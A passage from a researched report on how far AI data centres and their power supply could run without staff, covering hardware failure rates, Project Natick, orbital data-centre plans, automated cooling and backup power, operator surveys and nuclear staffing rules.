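|---|---|---|
| That GPU only | 70% | 16% |
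| A server of 8 GPUs | 6% | 67% |
| A rack of 72 GPUs | Almost none | 96% |

At an annual failure rate of 9% per GPU, a rack of 72 has its first failure after an average of 56 days. Leaving failed GPUs in place can therefore work only if software can keep using a server when seven of its eight GPUs work, or a rack when 60 of its 72 do.

Shared parts are harder to work around. If a rack's only coolant loop or main switch fails, the whole rack stops, even if its GPUs still work. If shared parts disabled 3% of racks a year, each GPU's effective failure rate would rise from 9% to 12%, and the four-year loss from 16% to 21%. At a gigawatt site, that extra loss would be worth about $1.2 billion. The 2011 study warned of even larger failures, such as a cooling fault that forces an operator to shut down a whole aisle.

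Designers can limit the damage by dividing the site into independent parts. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, the design study whose robots repair one another, gives each 100-kilowatt node its own power and cooling. Its one-megawatt cluster has ten active nodes and one spare. The study aims to keep complete node losses to 1 to 3% a year and sizes its stock of spares for deliveries six months apart. At 3%, once the spare has replaced a failed node, the chance of losing another within six months is about 14%. Repairable sites on the ground can keep fewer spares because new parts arrive in days.

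Chips could also fail more gradually. *Oobleck* (2025) proposes accelerators, chips specialised for particular calculations, that slow down with each fault but keep running. In its simulation of 10,000 chips over four years, operators replaced fewer than one chip on average, at fault rates that would have required replacing over 50 ordinary chips. The simulated chips fail at the third fault. If that held at a fault rate of 9% a year, about 60 chips in 10,000 would fail within four years, compared with about 3,000 if chips failed at the first fault. But many of the faults Meta counted were in memory, and a chip that can bypass a broken calculating circuit may not be able to bypass broken memory.

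### Two years on the seabed

The best-known trial of unrepaired servers is Microsoft's Project Natick. In spring 2018 the company lowered a steel vessel the size of a shipping container 117 feet (36 metres) to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland. The sealed vessel held 864 servers in dry nitrogen, according to Microsoft, and nobody touched them for two years.

DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* gives slightly different counts. By its count, six of 855 submerged servers failed in 25 months, compared with eight of 135 in an ordinary data centre on land. That is 0.7% against 5.9%, a ratio of 8.4, which fits Microsoft's claim of one-eighth the failure rate. Because there were only 14 failures, a standard calculation of the uncertainty puts the ratio between about 3 and 24, but the submerged servers almost certainly did better.

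Microsoft's team thought the main reasons were the nitrogen, which corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and the absence of people bumping into components. Steady temperatures may also have helped. The trial changed all of these at once, so its results can't separate their effects. If nitrogen mattered most, an operator on land could fill a hall with it, but technicians would then need breathing equipment to go in. If people bumping into components was the main problem, a careful robot might bring much of the benefit in ordinary air.

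About 0.33% of Natick's servers failed each year. At that rate, a gigawatt of unrepaired hardware would lose 0.7% of its computing time over four years, worth about $170 million. That is close to the $108 million for technicians' pay, so leaving failed servers in place would start to make financial sense. At the 2.9% annual failure rate of the servers on land, the loss would be $1.4 billion.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) argues that failures in sealed capsules could compound over two years or more, making the capsules progressively worse than clusters on land. At the failure rate measured in Natick, this would hardly matter, because more than 98% of the servers would survive five years. The concern is more serious for AI hardware, which uses much more power per server and may fail far more often. Natick also ended too early to show how its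 servers would have aged.

Microsoft later dropped the idea. "I'm not building subsea data centers anywhere in the world," Noelle Walsh, the head of its data-centre division, told DCD. She said Natick had worked, and that the company was now more focused in its experiments. She did not cite a technical fault. Size may have been one obstacle. Microsoft had talked of linking a dozen or more vessels to offer its full cloud service, but that would be about 10,000 servers, fewer than a single 100,000-GPU cluster needs. Each launch or recovery took a full day and required unusually calm seas. The Chinese company Highlander has since put a 1,433-ton commercial data centre underwater off Hainan island.

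When asked whether Natick might lead to data centres staffed only by robots, Walsh said Microsoft was looking at robots mainly for moving heavy servers and that it still needed people.

### Data centres in orbit

Most designs for orbital data centres assume from the start that failed hardware will be left in place, because technicians can't readily reach a satellite. Orbit is attractive for its solar power. In the right orbit, a solar panel is in sunlight almost all the time and, Forethought estimates, produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground.

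So far companies have launched only small tests. In 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 satellites in orbit and has run a language model on them. Google launched its first AI satellite in October 2026, and it can run for only 15 minutes at a time, according to Engadget's *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to send satellite data centers into orbit* (2026). Google's next satellites, each with about as much computing power as one server rack, are due to launch in early 2029.

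SpaceX's plan, called Starmind, is far larger. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised up to one million data-centre satellites, according to Digital Journal's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). The licence requires SpaceX to have just one satellite in place by November 2033, and SpaceX posted no bond, according to Canales's *Starmind* (2026). Each satellite would hold about 72 Nvidia chips, the equivalent of one rack, according to Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project*. UNN's *Nvidia and SpaceX are preparing to send a supercomputer into space* (2026) reports that Nvidia has redesigned its Vera Rubin system for the satellites and that the first launch is due in 2027.

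SpaceX appears to have no plans for repairs. Its *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, part of its application to the FCC, states that its satellites "do not conduct proximity operations", meaning that they don't deliberately fly close to other spacecraft, as a repair robot would have to. The satellites carry backup propulsion, and at the end of their lives they burn up in the atmosphere or move to a disposal orbit. Because each satellite has its own power and cooling, a failed coolant loop would disable only 72 chips.

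Replacing whole satellites would take many rocket launches. *SpaceX’s orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste* points out that a fleet of one million satellites would retire about 200,000 a year if the chips last five years. The specifications on SpaceX's *Starmind* web page imply that each satellite weighs about 2.1 tonnes. A Starship rocket that carries 150 tonnes could lift 70 of them, so replacements alone would need nearly 2,900 launches a year. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared. Those launches could sustain a fleet of about 50,000 satellites, totalling roughly six gigawatts.

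Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He cites four independent cost models, which estimate that computing in orbit costs from 1.5 to more than three times as much as on the ground. He used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned against the licence, but SpaceX itself has told investors that the plan is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to Via Satellite's *Space Is Coming for Silicon* (2026).

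Forethought is more optimistic, provided that launches become much cheaper. It estimates that a gigawatt would cost $37.6 billion over five years on the ground with a grid connection. In orbit, it would cost $48.2 billion if launch cost $250 per kilogram, and $35.0 billion at $100. Launch costs about $1,500 per kilogram today, so the disagreement is mostly about whether Starship can fly often and cheaply.

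In Forethought's model, the lack of repairs matters less than launch prices. A 9% yearly failure rate leaves a satellite fleet with 38% less computing after five years, so Forethought adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips, which an operator on the ground would also have to replace. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, this adds about $2.6 billion per gigawatt. But 38% is the loss at the end of the fifth year, and the average loss over the five years is about 20%. Launching a quarter more capacity would make up for that, at an added cost of about $1.7 billion per gigawatt. The failure rate is more uncertain than this correction, because nobody has run large numbers of AI chips in orbit for years.

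In contrast to SpaceX's approach, the design study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory relies on robots to service the satellites. It estimates 393 to 419 maintenance operations a year per megawatt. About 70 of these deal with failed or worn-out parts and the rest are planned upgrades, so most of the work would remain even if no part failed or wore out. The robots would need 560 to 700 hours a year per megawatt. At 1,760 hours a year per worker, that equals 0.32 to 0.40 workers per megawatt, which is within the staffing range for gigawatt campuses on the ground.

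The robots would also have to be very dependable. A one-gigawatt orbital data centre would need about 400,000 robotic operations a year. If the robots couldn't recover from one in 1,000, the study's upper limit, about 400 a year would need outside help. The study's cost cases include occasional human visits for data centres of tens of megawatts, and dedicated personnel for those of several hundred megawatts to gigawatts. The study presents these as tests of its assumptions rather than forecasts, but they suggest that a large enough orbital data centre might have technicians.

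### Where the work goes

Fail in place moves much of the work from the data centre to a factory. SpaceX is building one in Bastrop, Texas, where it hopes to start producing satellites in late 2027. To replace 200,000 satellites a year, the factory and any others like it would need to finish about 550 a day. Workers or machines would install the chips, connect the cables and coolant lines, and test everything more thoroughly than for a data centre on the ground, since nobody could fix a loose connector after launch. Other people would prepare the rockets and run the ground stations and mission control.

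Natick moved work in the same way. A marine crew lowered and raised the vessel, and staff from its manufacturer, Naval Group, unbolted the end and slid out the racks for Microsoft's researchers to examine. A fleet of such vessels would need the same work about every five years, when Microsoft expected to replace all the servers.

Factory work is easier to automate than repairs in a crowded hall, because identical units arrive in a known position and designers can arrange the line around the machines. One factory workforce can also serve many data centres. On land, however, the building's pumps, breakers and generators would still need repair even if complete racks were replaced, and their failures can stop every server at once.

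## Can software run the power and cooling inside the building?

Automatic controls already run a data centre's power and cooling for most of the year. Facilities engineers maintain the equipment and handle the failures that the controls can't.

### When the grid fails

When the grid supply stops, a data centre can switch to backup power without anyone intervening. The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over within milliseconds and powers the servers from its batteries. A controller waits a few seconds in case the problem is only a brief dip, then starts the diesel generators, which usually reach full speed in 10 to 15 seconds. Transfer switches then disconnect the building from the grid and connect it to the generators. The batteries typically last about five minutes at full load, much longer than the switch takes if everything works.

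Cooling takes longer to recover. The largest cooling machines often have no battery supply, so they stop when grid power fails and restart on generator power. The controller starts them in stages to avoid overloading the generators. Pumps and fans are running again within seconds, but a chiller, which refrigerates the cooling water, can take several minutes.

AI racks need cooling sooner than that. If 100 litres of water circulate through a 120-kilowatt rack and nothing removes the heat, the water warms by 120 ÷ (100 × 4.19), or about 0.29°C a second (17°C a minute). Designers therefore often put the pumps on battery power and keep tanks of cold water in reserve. If the chips still get too hot, they slow down and then shut off.

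Going back to the grid is less automatic. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* describes controls that move a data centre to backup power after three voltage dips in a minute. It then stays on backup until someone transfers it back by hand. Savalia's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) says the need for a manual return depends partly on the equipment. A UPS that uses batteries and electronics returns quickly, but one built around a diesel engine and a spinning generator usually needs a person to switch it back.

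An engineer also steps in when part of the starting sequence fails. If a generator doesn't start, the engineer looks for a closed fuel valve, a flat starter battery or a tripped emergency stop, and tries again. If a transfer switch sticks, the engineer may be able to move it with a handle, after making sure the grid and the generators can't feed the same circuit at once. If the batteries last five minutes and the engineer takes two to reach the right room, three are left to fix the problem. An engineer working remotely could save the running jobs and operate motorised breakers, but couldn't free a jammed one.

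These failures are a common cause of outages. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports on 129 respondents whose organisations had suffered major power-related outages. Asked for up to three common causes, 39% named UPS failures, 34% the switches that transfer the load from the grid, and 28% generators.

Spare equipment protects a site better than an engineer who responds quickly. Suppose a site needs ten generators and each fails to start 1% of the time. With exactly ten, at least one would fail in about 10% of power cuts. With eleven, the site would fall short only if at least two failed, which would happen in about 0.5% of power cuts. This assumes that the generators fail independently, but cold weather can thicken the diesel and stop several at once.

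Some operators leave out backup equipment. *An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips* (Rojas, 2026) describes an AI site with no UPS batteries or generators. It relies on a grid supply that works 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes without power a year. This could be a reasonable choice for training, because a job on 100,000 GPUs already stops dozens of times a day due to faults. A few power cuts a year would add little to that, although each would stop the whole site. Engineers also have no backup equipment to maintain. However, the trend may be towards more backup. Donnellan and colleagues say that some large training sites copied the low-backup designs of cryptocurrency mines, but that more recent ones seem to have more protection.

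### Software that controls the cooling

Even without AI, each cooling unit typically has a controller that works like a thermostat, speeding up the fan or opening a water valve when the air gets too warm, so engineers don't have to keep adjusting the fans. But these controllers act separately, and engineers tune them cautiously. AI software can save electricity by coordinating all the units.

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced software that recommended cooling settings, which operators then entered themselves. The operators found this too much work and asked whether the software could make the changes directly. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes the system that followed in 2018. Every five minutes the system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use,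 and chose the combination that would use the least energy within its safety limits. It discarded any action with a low confidence score. A separate control system in the data centre then checked each instruction against its own limits. Operators could switch the AI off at any time, and the ordinary automatic controls would take over.

DeepMind reported average savings of about 30% after several months. Google had earlier claimed savings of up to 40% for the system that made recommendations. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted that claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings aren't always comparable and may not predict what another site would save.

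*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent trial in much more detail. The software was tested in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China during 2024. Reinforcement learning normally means learning by trial and error, which is unacceptable in a room full of customers' servers, so the researchers used an offline version that learns from past operating records. It ran for more than 2,000 hours in total, used 14 to 21% less energy than the ordinary controllers, and never broke a temperature or operating limit.

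The operator let the software control only fan speeds and water valves, not the chillers or the temperature of the water they supplied. At first the software ran four of a room's 11 cooling units. The operator then let it run six and, once that had worked, all 11. The air supplied to the servers had to stay below 25°C.

Most of the saving came from running the fans more slowly. A fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so running it 10% slower uses about 27% less power. But the measured saving covers only the cooling units inside the rooms. Their energy use fell from about 6% of the servers' consumption to 4.85% in one room, and from 4.4% to 3.4% in the other, a reduction equal to only about 1% of the servers' electricity use. The software also opened the water valves slightly wider, which may have moved some of the cooling work to the chillers, which the measurement didn't include.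 The highest savings, of 20 and 21%, came from comparing autumn days with a baseline from May. Comparisons within the same week in May gave 14 to 18%.

The safety record is encouraging but short. By a standard calculation, a system with no violations in 2,000 hours could still have a true rate of up to about 13 a year. The servers in each room also drew only about 600 kilowatts, as much as five 120-kilowatt AI racks. They were cooled by air, so the trial provides little evidence about halls where liquid cools the chips.

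Such software also cannot guarantee conditions inside the building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes limits on actions from limits on future sensor readings. A programmer can make it impossible for software to set a fan below half speed, but cannot guarantee that the room will stay below 25°C, because that also depends on the servers, the weather and whether the fan works.

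Commercial use is growing within similar limits. FLUIX AI (2026), which sells cooling software, announced that the data-centre company TenHats had agreed to keep using the software to control its cooling continuously, within limits that operators approve. This should reduce electricity bills but probably not the number of engineers, because the software mostly replaces other automatic controls.

### What operators would allow

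Uptime Institute has asked data-centre operators which operational decisions they would let an adequately trained AI system make. The question received 630 answers in Uptime Institute (2025) and 613 in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026).

| Use of AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predicting when equipment needs maintenance | 70% | 65% |
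| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as temperature settings | 35% | 31% |
| Arranging staff shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

Adjusting a temperature setting within a fixed range is a much smaller step than changing a configuration, which could mean altering which equipment feeds which room. Twice as many operators would let software adjust the temperature, but that is still under a third of them. In both rows, the change between the two years is small enough to be due to chance.

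The expectation that AI would reduce human error fell much more clearly. In 2025, 51% of 633 respondents saw fewer human errors as a benefit of using AI, compared with 40% of 618 in 2026. The share expecting AI to reduce staffing also fell, from 22% to 18%. Donnellan and colleagues think the growing caution is probably a reaction to repeated reports of mistakes by AI systems in businesses. Few operators have used AI designed for data centres, so opinions could change quickly once more of them do.

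Respondents already let a controller switch an entire building to generators without human approval, but that controller follows a fixed sequence that engineers can test in advance. AI software may respond differently to a combination of readings that nobody has tested. The survey also didn't specify a type of AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of a chatbot rather than a system like DeepMind's.

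### Would fewer people mean fewer outages?

Human error contributes to many outages, but removing people may not make a data centre more reliable. In the outage analysis, 92% of 220 respondents said human error had played at least a minor part in their organisation's significant outages, though only about three in ten called it a major contributor. Of the 199 who described how people had contributed, 59% said staff had failed to follow procedures, and 36% said the procedures themselves were wrong. Nearly a quarter blamed understaffing, which cutting jobs would make worse.

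Automation doesn't remove all of these errors, because people still write the software and choose its settings. They can build a faulty procedure into the code.

A bigger problem with the argument is that the figures leave out the outages that people prevent. Uptime keeps a confidential database of incidents, many of them near misses, but Donnellan and colleagues exclude it from their analysis. *How data center pros handle a snow day* (Hurley, 2026) gives two examples of outages that technicians may have prevented. During a January storm, three to five technicians stayed at a data centre in North Carolina for 48 hours and made rounds every hour. A generator's fuel line was starting to gel, and restarting the generator got the fuel flowing again. In Houston, technicians sealed a leak from frozen pipes before it could disable an air-conditioning unit. Neither fault would necessarily have caused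 an outage if left alone.

Suppose a data centre has ten outages, and nine would not have happened without human error. If its staff also prevented nine outages that software would have missed, removing the staff would leave the total at ten. If they prevented 20, removing them would raise the total to 21. The 92% figure can't show which case is closer to the truth.

Some human errors also happen during necessary maintenance. In late 2025, a mistake during cooling-system maintenance caused a chiller to fail at a CyrusOne data centre. The resulting 11-hour outage disrupted global trading systems. Earlier that year, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were removing it from a South Korean government site, and the fire destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data. Skipping the maintenance would have avoided both errors but would eventually have caused other failures. A robot could reduce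 such errors only if it could do the maintenance itself.

Automation can also repeat one mistake across many buildings at once, whereas a person's mistake usually affects only one. In another outage of late 2025, faulty software at Amazon Web Services spread incorrect internet address records and disrupted thousands of companies. Automatic controls can also cause trouble when they work as designed. In July 2026 a power line fault in Ashburn, Virginia, prompted data centres to switch to backup power, and over three gigawatts of demand disappeared from the grid almost instantly, according to pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026). The switch protected each site's servers, but losing that much demand so suddenly can destabilise the grid. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, had warned about this risk in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive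 Load Reductions* after a similar event in 2024.

Better automation will probably reduce outages overall. The best evidence would come from comparing similar sites with different staffing levels and counting both their outages and the faults that staff caught in time.

### Keeping in practice

Engineers get less practice as automatic controls improve. If the site with eleven generators had two power cuts a year, it would be short of generators about once a century. Five people share each round-the-clock post, so each would have only a one-in-five chance of being on duty when it happened. Whoever was on duty would have about five minutes to respond correctly.

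Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) calls the loss of skills "an often-overlooked operational risk" of AI tools. If software sorts the alarms every day, engineers may become slower at interpreting them when the software fails. Uptime also says that AI could simplify some roles and help employers fill entry-level jobs sooner. But that could leave a site with people who have never worked without the software.

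Operators can rehearse failures on a simulator or by disconnecting part of a building from the grid. A real disconnection is better practice, but it can cause an outage. Alternatively, one specialist team could look after many sites and gain experience from their real failures. A team covering 50 sites like this one would face a generator shortage about every two years, which is often enough to learn from. But the team would have to work remotely, because it couldn't drive to most of the sites before the batteries ran out.

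### Maintenance by hand

Software can identify when equipment needs attention, but people still do most of the physical work. To service switchgear, engineers isolate a section, withdraw the breakers, clean the contacts and pass a test current through each breaker to check that it trips at the right level. A mistake can cause an explosive electric arc. Engineers can withdraw some breakers from outside the room with a remote-controlled tool, but someone has to fit the tool first.

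Technicians replace the pumps' bearings and seals, test the backup batteries, and swap out old ones, which are heavy and may still hold a charge. They regularly sample the coolant, because corrosion or bacteria can clog the narrow channels that carry it past the chips. They also change filters, release trapped air and find leaks. Sensors for heat, vibration and moisture can replace many inspection rounds, but technicians still have to tighten leaking joints.

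Spare equipment lets the servers keep running during maintenance, but no spare is left while one unit is out of service. As with server repairs, a small site could leave much of this work to visiting crews, but a gigawatt campus would keep them busy all year. Backing up the campus's full load with three-megawatt generators would take at least 334 generators. If each needed two people for one day of servicing a year, that job alone would take about 5,300 hours of work annually, or three full-time workers.

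AI may also wear the equipment out faster. When thousands of chips start and stop calculating together, a data centre's power demand can jump or fall within a fraction of a second. Malik spoke to more than three dozen power experts for *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, and almost all said the strain was evident. Batteries, generators and cooling systems are malfunctioning or wearing out far sooner than expected. Unless operators can smooth out these swings, AI data centres may need more maintenance per megawatt than the older data centres that many staffing estimates are based on.

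## Could the electricity supply run without people?

A data centre's batteries and generators can cover a power cut, but the rest of the time the site depends on power plants, fuel suppliers and power lines. Much of this system already runs automatically from minute to minute. People keep it going over days and months by delivering fuel, repairing equipment and restarting whatever has stopped.

### From the gas well to the substation

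A gas-fired plant depends on crews who maintain the wells and treatment plants, inspect the pipelines, and repair the compressors that keep the gas moving. A coal plant needs train crews to deliver coal and workers to move it from the stockpile to the conveyors. A large nuclear reactor needs hundreds of extra workers every 18 to 24 months, when it shuts down to refuel. Dams, wind turbines and solar panels need no fuel deliveries.

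At a power plant, operators start and stop the machines, respond to alarms and walk round looking for faults. Operators at the now-closed Vermont Yankee nuclear plant once found about 60 gallons (225 litres) of water a minute escaping from a cooling tower, according to Scientific American's *Lights Out?*. Mechanics and electricians do the repairs.

Between the plant and the data centre, grid operators decide which plants should run, and line crews trim trees, inspect towers and replace worn equipment. Crews also restore the lines after storms, which may be the hardest of these jobs to automate because the damage is different every time and often lies beyond a blocked road. Software can isolate a broken section and send power another way, but fallen lines still need physical repair.

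A failure at one stage can spread to the others. In February 2021, cold weather in Texas raised demand and disabled power plants and the equipment that supplied them with fuel, as Crump (2022) explains in *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?*. Grid operators had to disconnect customers, which cut power to some of the gas equipment and reduced the fuel supply further.

### Balancing the grid

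Supply has to match demand at every moment. When supply falls short, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 60 hertz (cycles a second). The initial rate of the drop, in hertz a second, is roughly

60 × (shortfall ÷ total generation) ÷ (2 × H)

The energy stored in a grid's spinning generators could often supply their full output for about four seconds. If such a grid had 70,000 megawatts of generation and suddenly lost 3,500, its frequency would fall from the normal 60 hertz by about 0.4 hertz a second (60 × 0.05 ÷ 8, where 0.05 is the share of generation lost and 8 is twice the four seconds). It would reach 59.3 hertz, where Texas starts cutting off customers automatically, in under two seconds. No person could react that quickly, so automatic controls on the turbines raise their output.

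People take over after that. North American reliability rules give grid operators 15 minutes to rebalance the system after a large plant fails, and another 90 minutes to restore the reserves they used. Software could do much of this too, as long as enough spare plants start when needed. If nobody repairs the plants that fail to start, the reserves shrink with each failure. An unattended grid might survive the loss of one large plant but collapse after the second or third. Restarting it without people would be harder, because crews have to bring plants and lines back in a careful sequence and fix whatever the collapse damaged.

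### Minutes, weeks or years?

Some writers on online forums argue that the electricity supply would keep running long after its workers were gone, with solar panels working for years and reactors and dams running unattended for weeks or months. Others expect most power plants to shut down within minutes. Much of this disagreement is about whether the grid would keep running, because even a working plant has to stop if it has nowhere to send its power.

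A reactor's fuel would last for months, but its protection systems would probably shut it down much sooner. The Straight Dope's popular column *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* cites two nuclear plant operators, who guessed informally that a modern plant might run unattended for a few days to a week, longer than a coal plant, unless something required an operator to respond.

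It also assumes that the grid stays up. Automatic systems shut a reactor down when its temperature, pressure or coolant flow goes outside set limits, and usually when the plant loses its grid connection. Nuclear plants across the northeastern United States shut down this way during the blackout of August 2003. Four reactors in Ontario reduced their output instead and waited to reconnect, but they had operators present.

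A nuclear reactor needs attention even after it shuts down, because it keeps giving off heat. A day after shutdown, a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still gives off about 14 megawatts, and many plants need pumps to remove it. If the grid is down, the pumps run on diesel generators, which typically have about a week's fuel. Newer designs can cool themselves for longer without help, and Westinghouse designed its AP1000 to do so for three days.

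Dams are a better case for the optimists. Operators already run many of them from distant control centres, and they use water stored in the reservoir, so they need no fuel deliveries. But a dam's output has to follow demand continuously. A contributor to the forum thread *How Long Would The Lights Stay On?* points out that this gets harder as the remaining grid shrinks, and the formula above supports this. If demand jumps by 100 megawatts, the frequency starts to fall by about 0.01 hertz a second on a 70,000-megawatt grid, but by about 0.75 hertz a second on an isolated 1,000-megawatt supply. AI data centres can cause jumps like that, so an isolated dam would need batteries to smooth them out.

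Most solar panels depend on the grid too. A contributor to another thread, *How long would electricity, TV, etc. keep going if all people disappeared?*, says grid-tied systems "will all shut down as soon as the grid is lost". This is broadly right, because they are designed to shut down so that they don't electrocute crews repairing a broken line. To run without the grid, a solar site needs batteries and inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into alternating current. The inverters must be able to set the current's frequency themselves. National Geographic expects local networks with solar, wind, storage and automatic controls to keep working with little human control, while the wider US system quickly stops.

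On-site gas plants depend on a pipeline. If its compressors stop, the gas still under pressure in the pipe might last from hours to a day or two. If the gas keeps coming, how long the plant runs depends on how often its turbines break down. Suppose a site has ten turbines, and each breaks down about every 60 days and needs a person to repair it. On average, the first would stop after six days, and half would be out of action after six weeks.

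The table separates losing a plant's own staff from losing everyone in the supply chain. The times are rough estimates based on how each kind of plant works, except for the operators' guess about reactors.

| Source | What would probably stop it first | If only the plant's staff left | If everyone left |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site gas turbines or engines | A fault nobody fixes, or loss of gas | Days to weeks | Hours to days |
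| Large reactor | Automatic shutdown | A few days to a week | Until the grid fails |
| Remotely run dam | Loss of the grid, a blocked water intake or a mechanical fault | Weeks to months | Until the grid fails |
| Solar and batteries, able to run alone | Inverter faults | Months at full output, years at part | Much the same |

If everyone left, the grid would probably keep running for hours or a few days, because automatic controls can handle the first failures. Coal plants would start to run out of fuel within about a day, since the bunkers that feed their boilers need regular refilling.

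### The staff that nuclear law requires

Federal rules require US reactors to have some staff whether or not machines could do their jobs. A plant with one large reactor must have four licensed operators on shift while it is running, one of them always at the controls, and at least ten armed responders to defend it against attack. Keeping one position filled around the clock takes about five employees, so these 14 positions need about 70 people. About 50 of them are guards, as many as JLARC estimates work in a typical data-centre building in total. A large plant also employs mechanics, engineers and radiation specialists, which brings its workforce to several hundred.

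The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which sets these rules, is rewriting many of them and has already changed the operator requirements for some new plants. Under its Part 53 rules, in force since 29 April 2026 according to the American Nuclear Society, a plant can qualify for simpler licensing if its safety in an accident doesn't rely on human action. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains that such a plant can use "generally licensed" operators, who don't need individual licences. The plant still needs operators but can train and replace them more easily.

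Another proposal, Part 57, would go much further for microreactors, which produce up to about 20 megawatts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants to get them to data centres, among other users, according to *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing* (Acharya, 2026). The NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would let owners apply to run them remotely or autonomously, with no full-time resident inspectors. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet.

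Fifty 20-megawatt reactors would supply a gigawatt. If each reactor needed four licensed operators on duty at all times, the fleet would have to employ about 1,000 to cover every shift. If one operator could oversee all fifty reactors, it would need only five. Microreactors are therefore unlikely to be affordable for data centres unless each operator can oversee many of them. Even then, the fleet would need people to maintain the turbines and generators, and to replace the fuel or the whole reactor.

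A reactor could qualify for Part 57 only if it contained no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium. Its worst plausible accident could expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources. Devanney argues in *Part 57* that the fuel limit could admit reactors of more than 500 megawatts, because designers can get more power from the same fuel by using it up faster. If so, remote operation could spread well beyond microreactors. He also notes that a plant could in theory have no staff on site, but only with the NRC's approval, and he expects the regulator to remain cautious.

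An executive order gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) until 23 November 2026 to issue its final rule on licensing microreactors, known as Part 57, according to the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). Part 57 was evidently still a proposal in October, when the NRC finalised a rule on data from demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* called that the first major reactor rule completed under the order. No commercial microreactor was operating anywhere in the world when the NRC released the Part 57 proposal in April, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules For New Era*.

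The requirement for armed guards may also change, including at existing plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal from June, would drop the minimum of ten armed responders and let each owner work out how many it needs. Owners could also rely on police or other armed responders based elsewhere, but would need the NRC's advance approval to rely on them entirely. A reactor could be exempt from most physical security rules if an attacker with the capabilities the NRC assumes could not cause a large release of radiation, even with nobody there to respond. It would still have to follow the rules on cybersecurity and staff vetting.

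In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), its chairman, Ho Nieh, says the proposal focuses on credible risks "without compromising security". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who has long campaigned for stronger nuclear security, says the aim is simply to save owners money. In the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he argues that local police have other priorities, might arrive late, and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists.

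The NRC's cost estimate suggests that it doesn't expect most owners to dismiss their guards. The agency estimates that the whole proposal would save $45 million to $52 million a year, or less than $1 million for each of the country's roughly 54 nuclear plants. If a guard costs $100,000 a year, that equals the cost of fewer than ten of the 50 people who fill the ten positions, and part of the saving comes from changes to drug testing and paperwork. But Lyman is concerned about what the rule would allow, and owners could cut more guards than the NRC expects.

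### Data-centre owners become power-plant operators

AI companies such as Oracle are starting to build their own power plants, partly because a grid connection can take years. A company that does this has to hire power-plant staff or pay a contractor who employs them.

The number of staff depends partly on the type of machine. Suppose a gigawatt campus continuously runs 100 gas engines of 10 megawatts each, and each engine needs two people for a day's service every 2,000 running hours. The campus would need 438 services a year, or about 7,000 hours of work, enough for four full-time workers. Keeping two operators on duty at all hours would add ten people. Major overhauls would need more people, though specialist firms usually do those. A few large turbines would need less routine servicing, but each breakdown would cut off more power.

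A data centre that generates its own power on site doesn't need the grid's line crews, but it still depends on the pipeline's workers. It also needs its own backup generators, whereas hundreds of plants on a grid share theirs. Suppose a campus needs ten 100-megawatt turbines, installs 13, and each one works 95% of the time. If they fail independently, the campus will be short of power for about 27 hours a year. If slower repairs reduced each turbine's availability to 90%, the shortage would rise to about 300 hours. For a campus that relies on its own plant, a quick repair crew is therefore worth far more than its wages.

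Donnellan and colleagues warn that nobody yet knows how reliable large on-site plants will be, especially those run by data-centre owners rather than power companies. Selling power to the grid, or cutting demand when the grid is under strain, may add to the risk. They also report that shortages have led some developers to buy second-hand equipment or parts from suppliers without a track record in data centres, and they believe this has contributed to several failures. Inexperienced owners with unfamiliar equipment will probably need more people at first.

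Diesel backup may not solve the problem, because a grid failure can also disrupt diesel deliveries.

### A solar site for 100 megawatts

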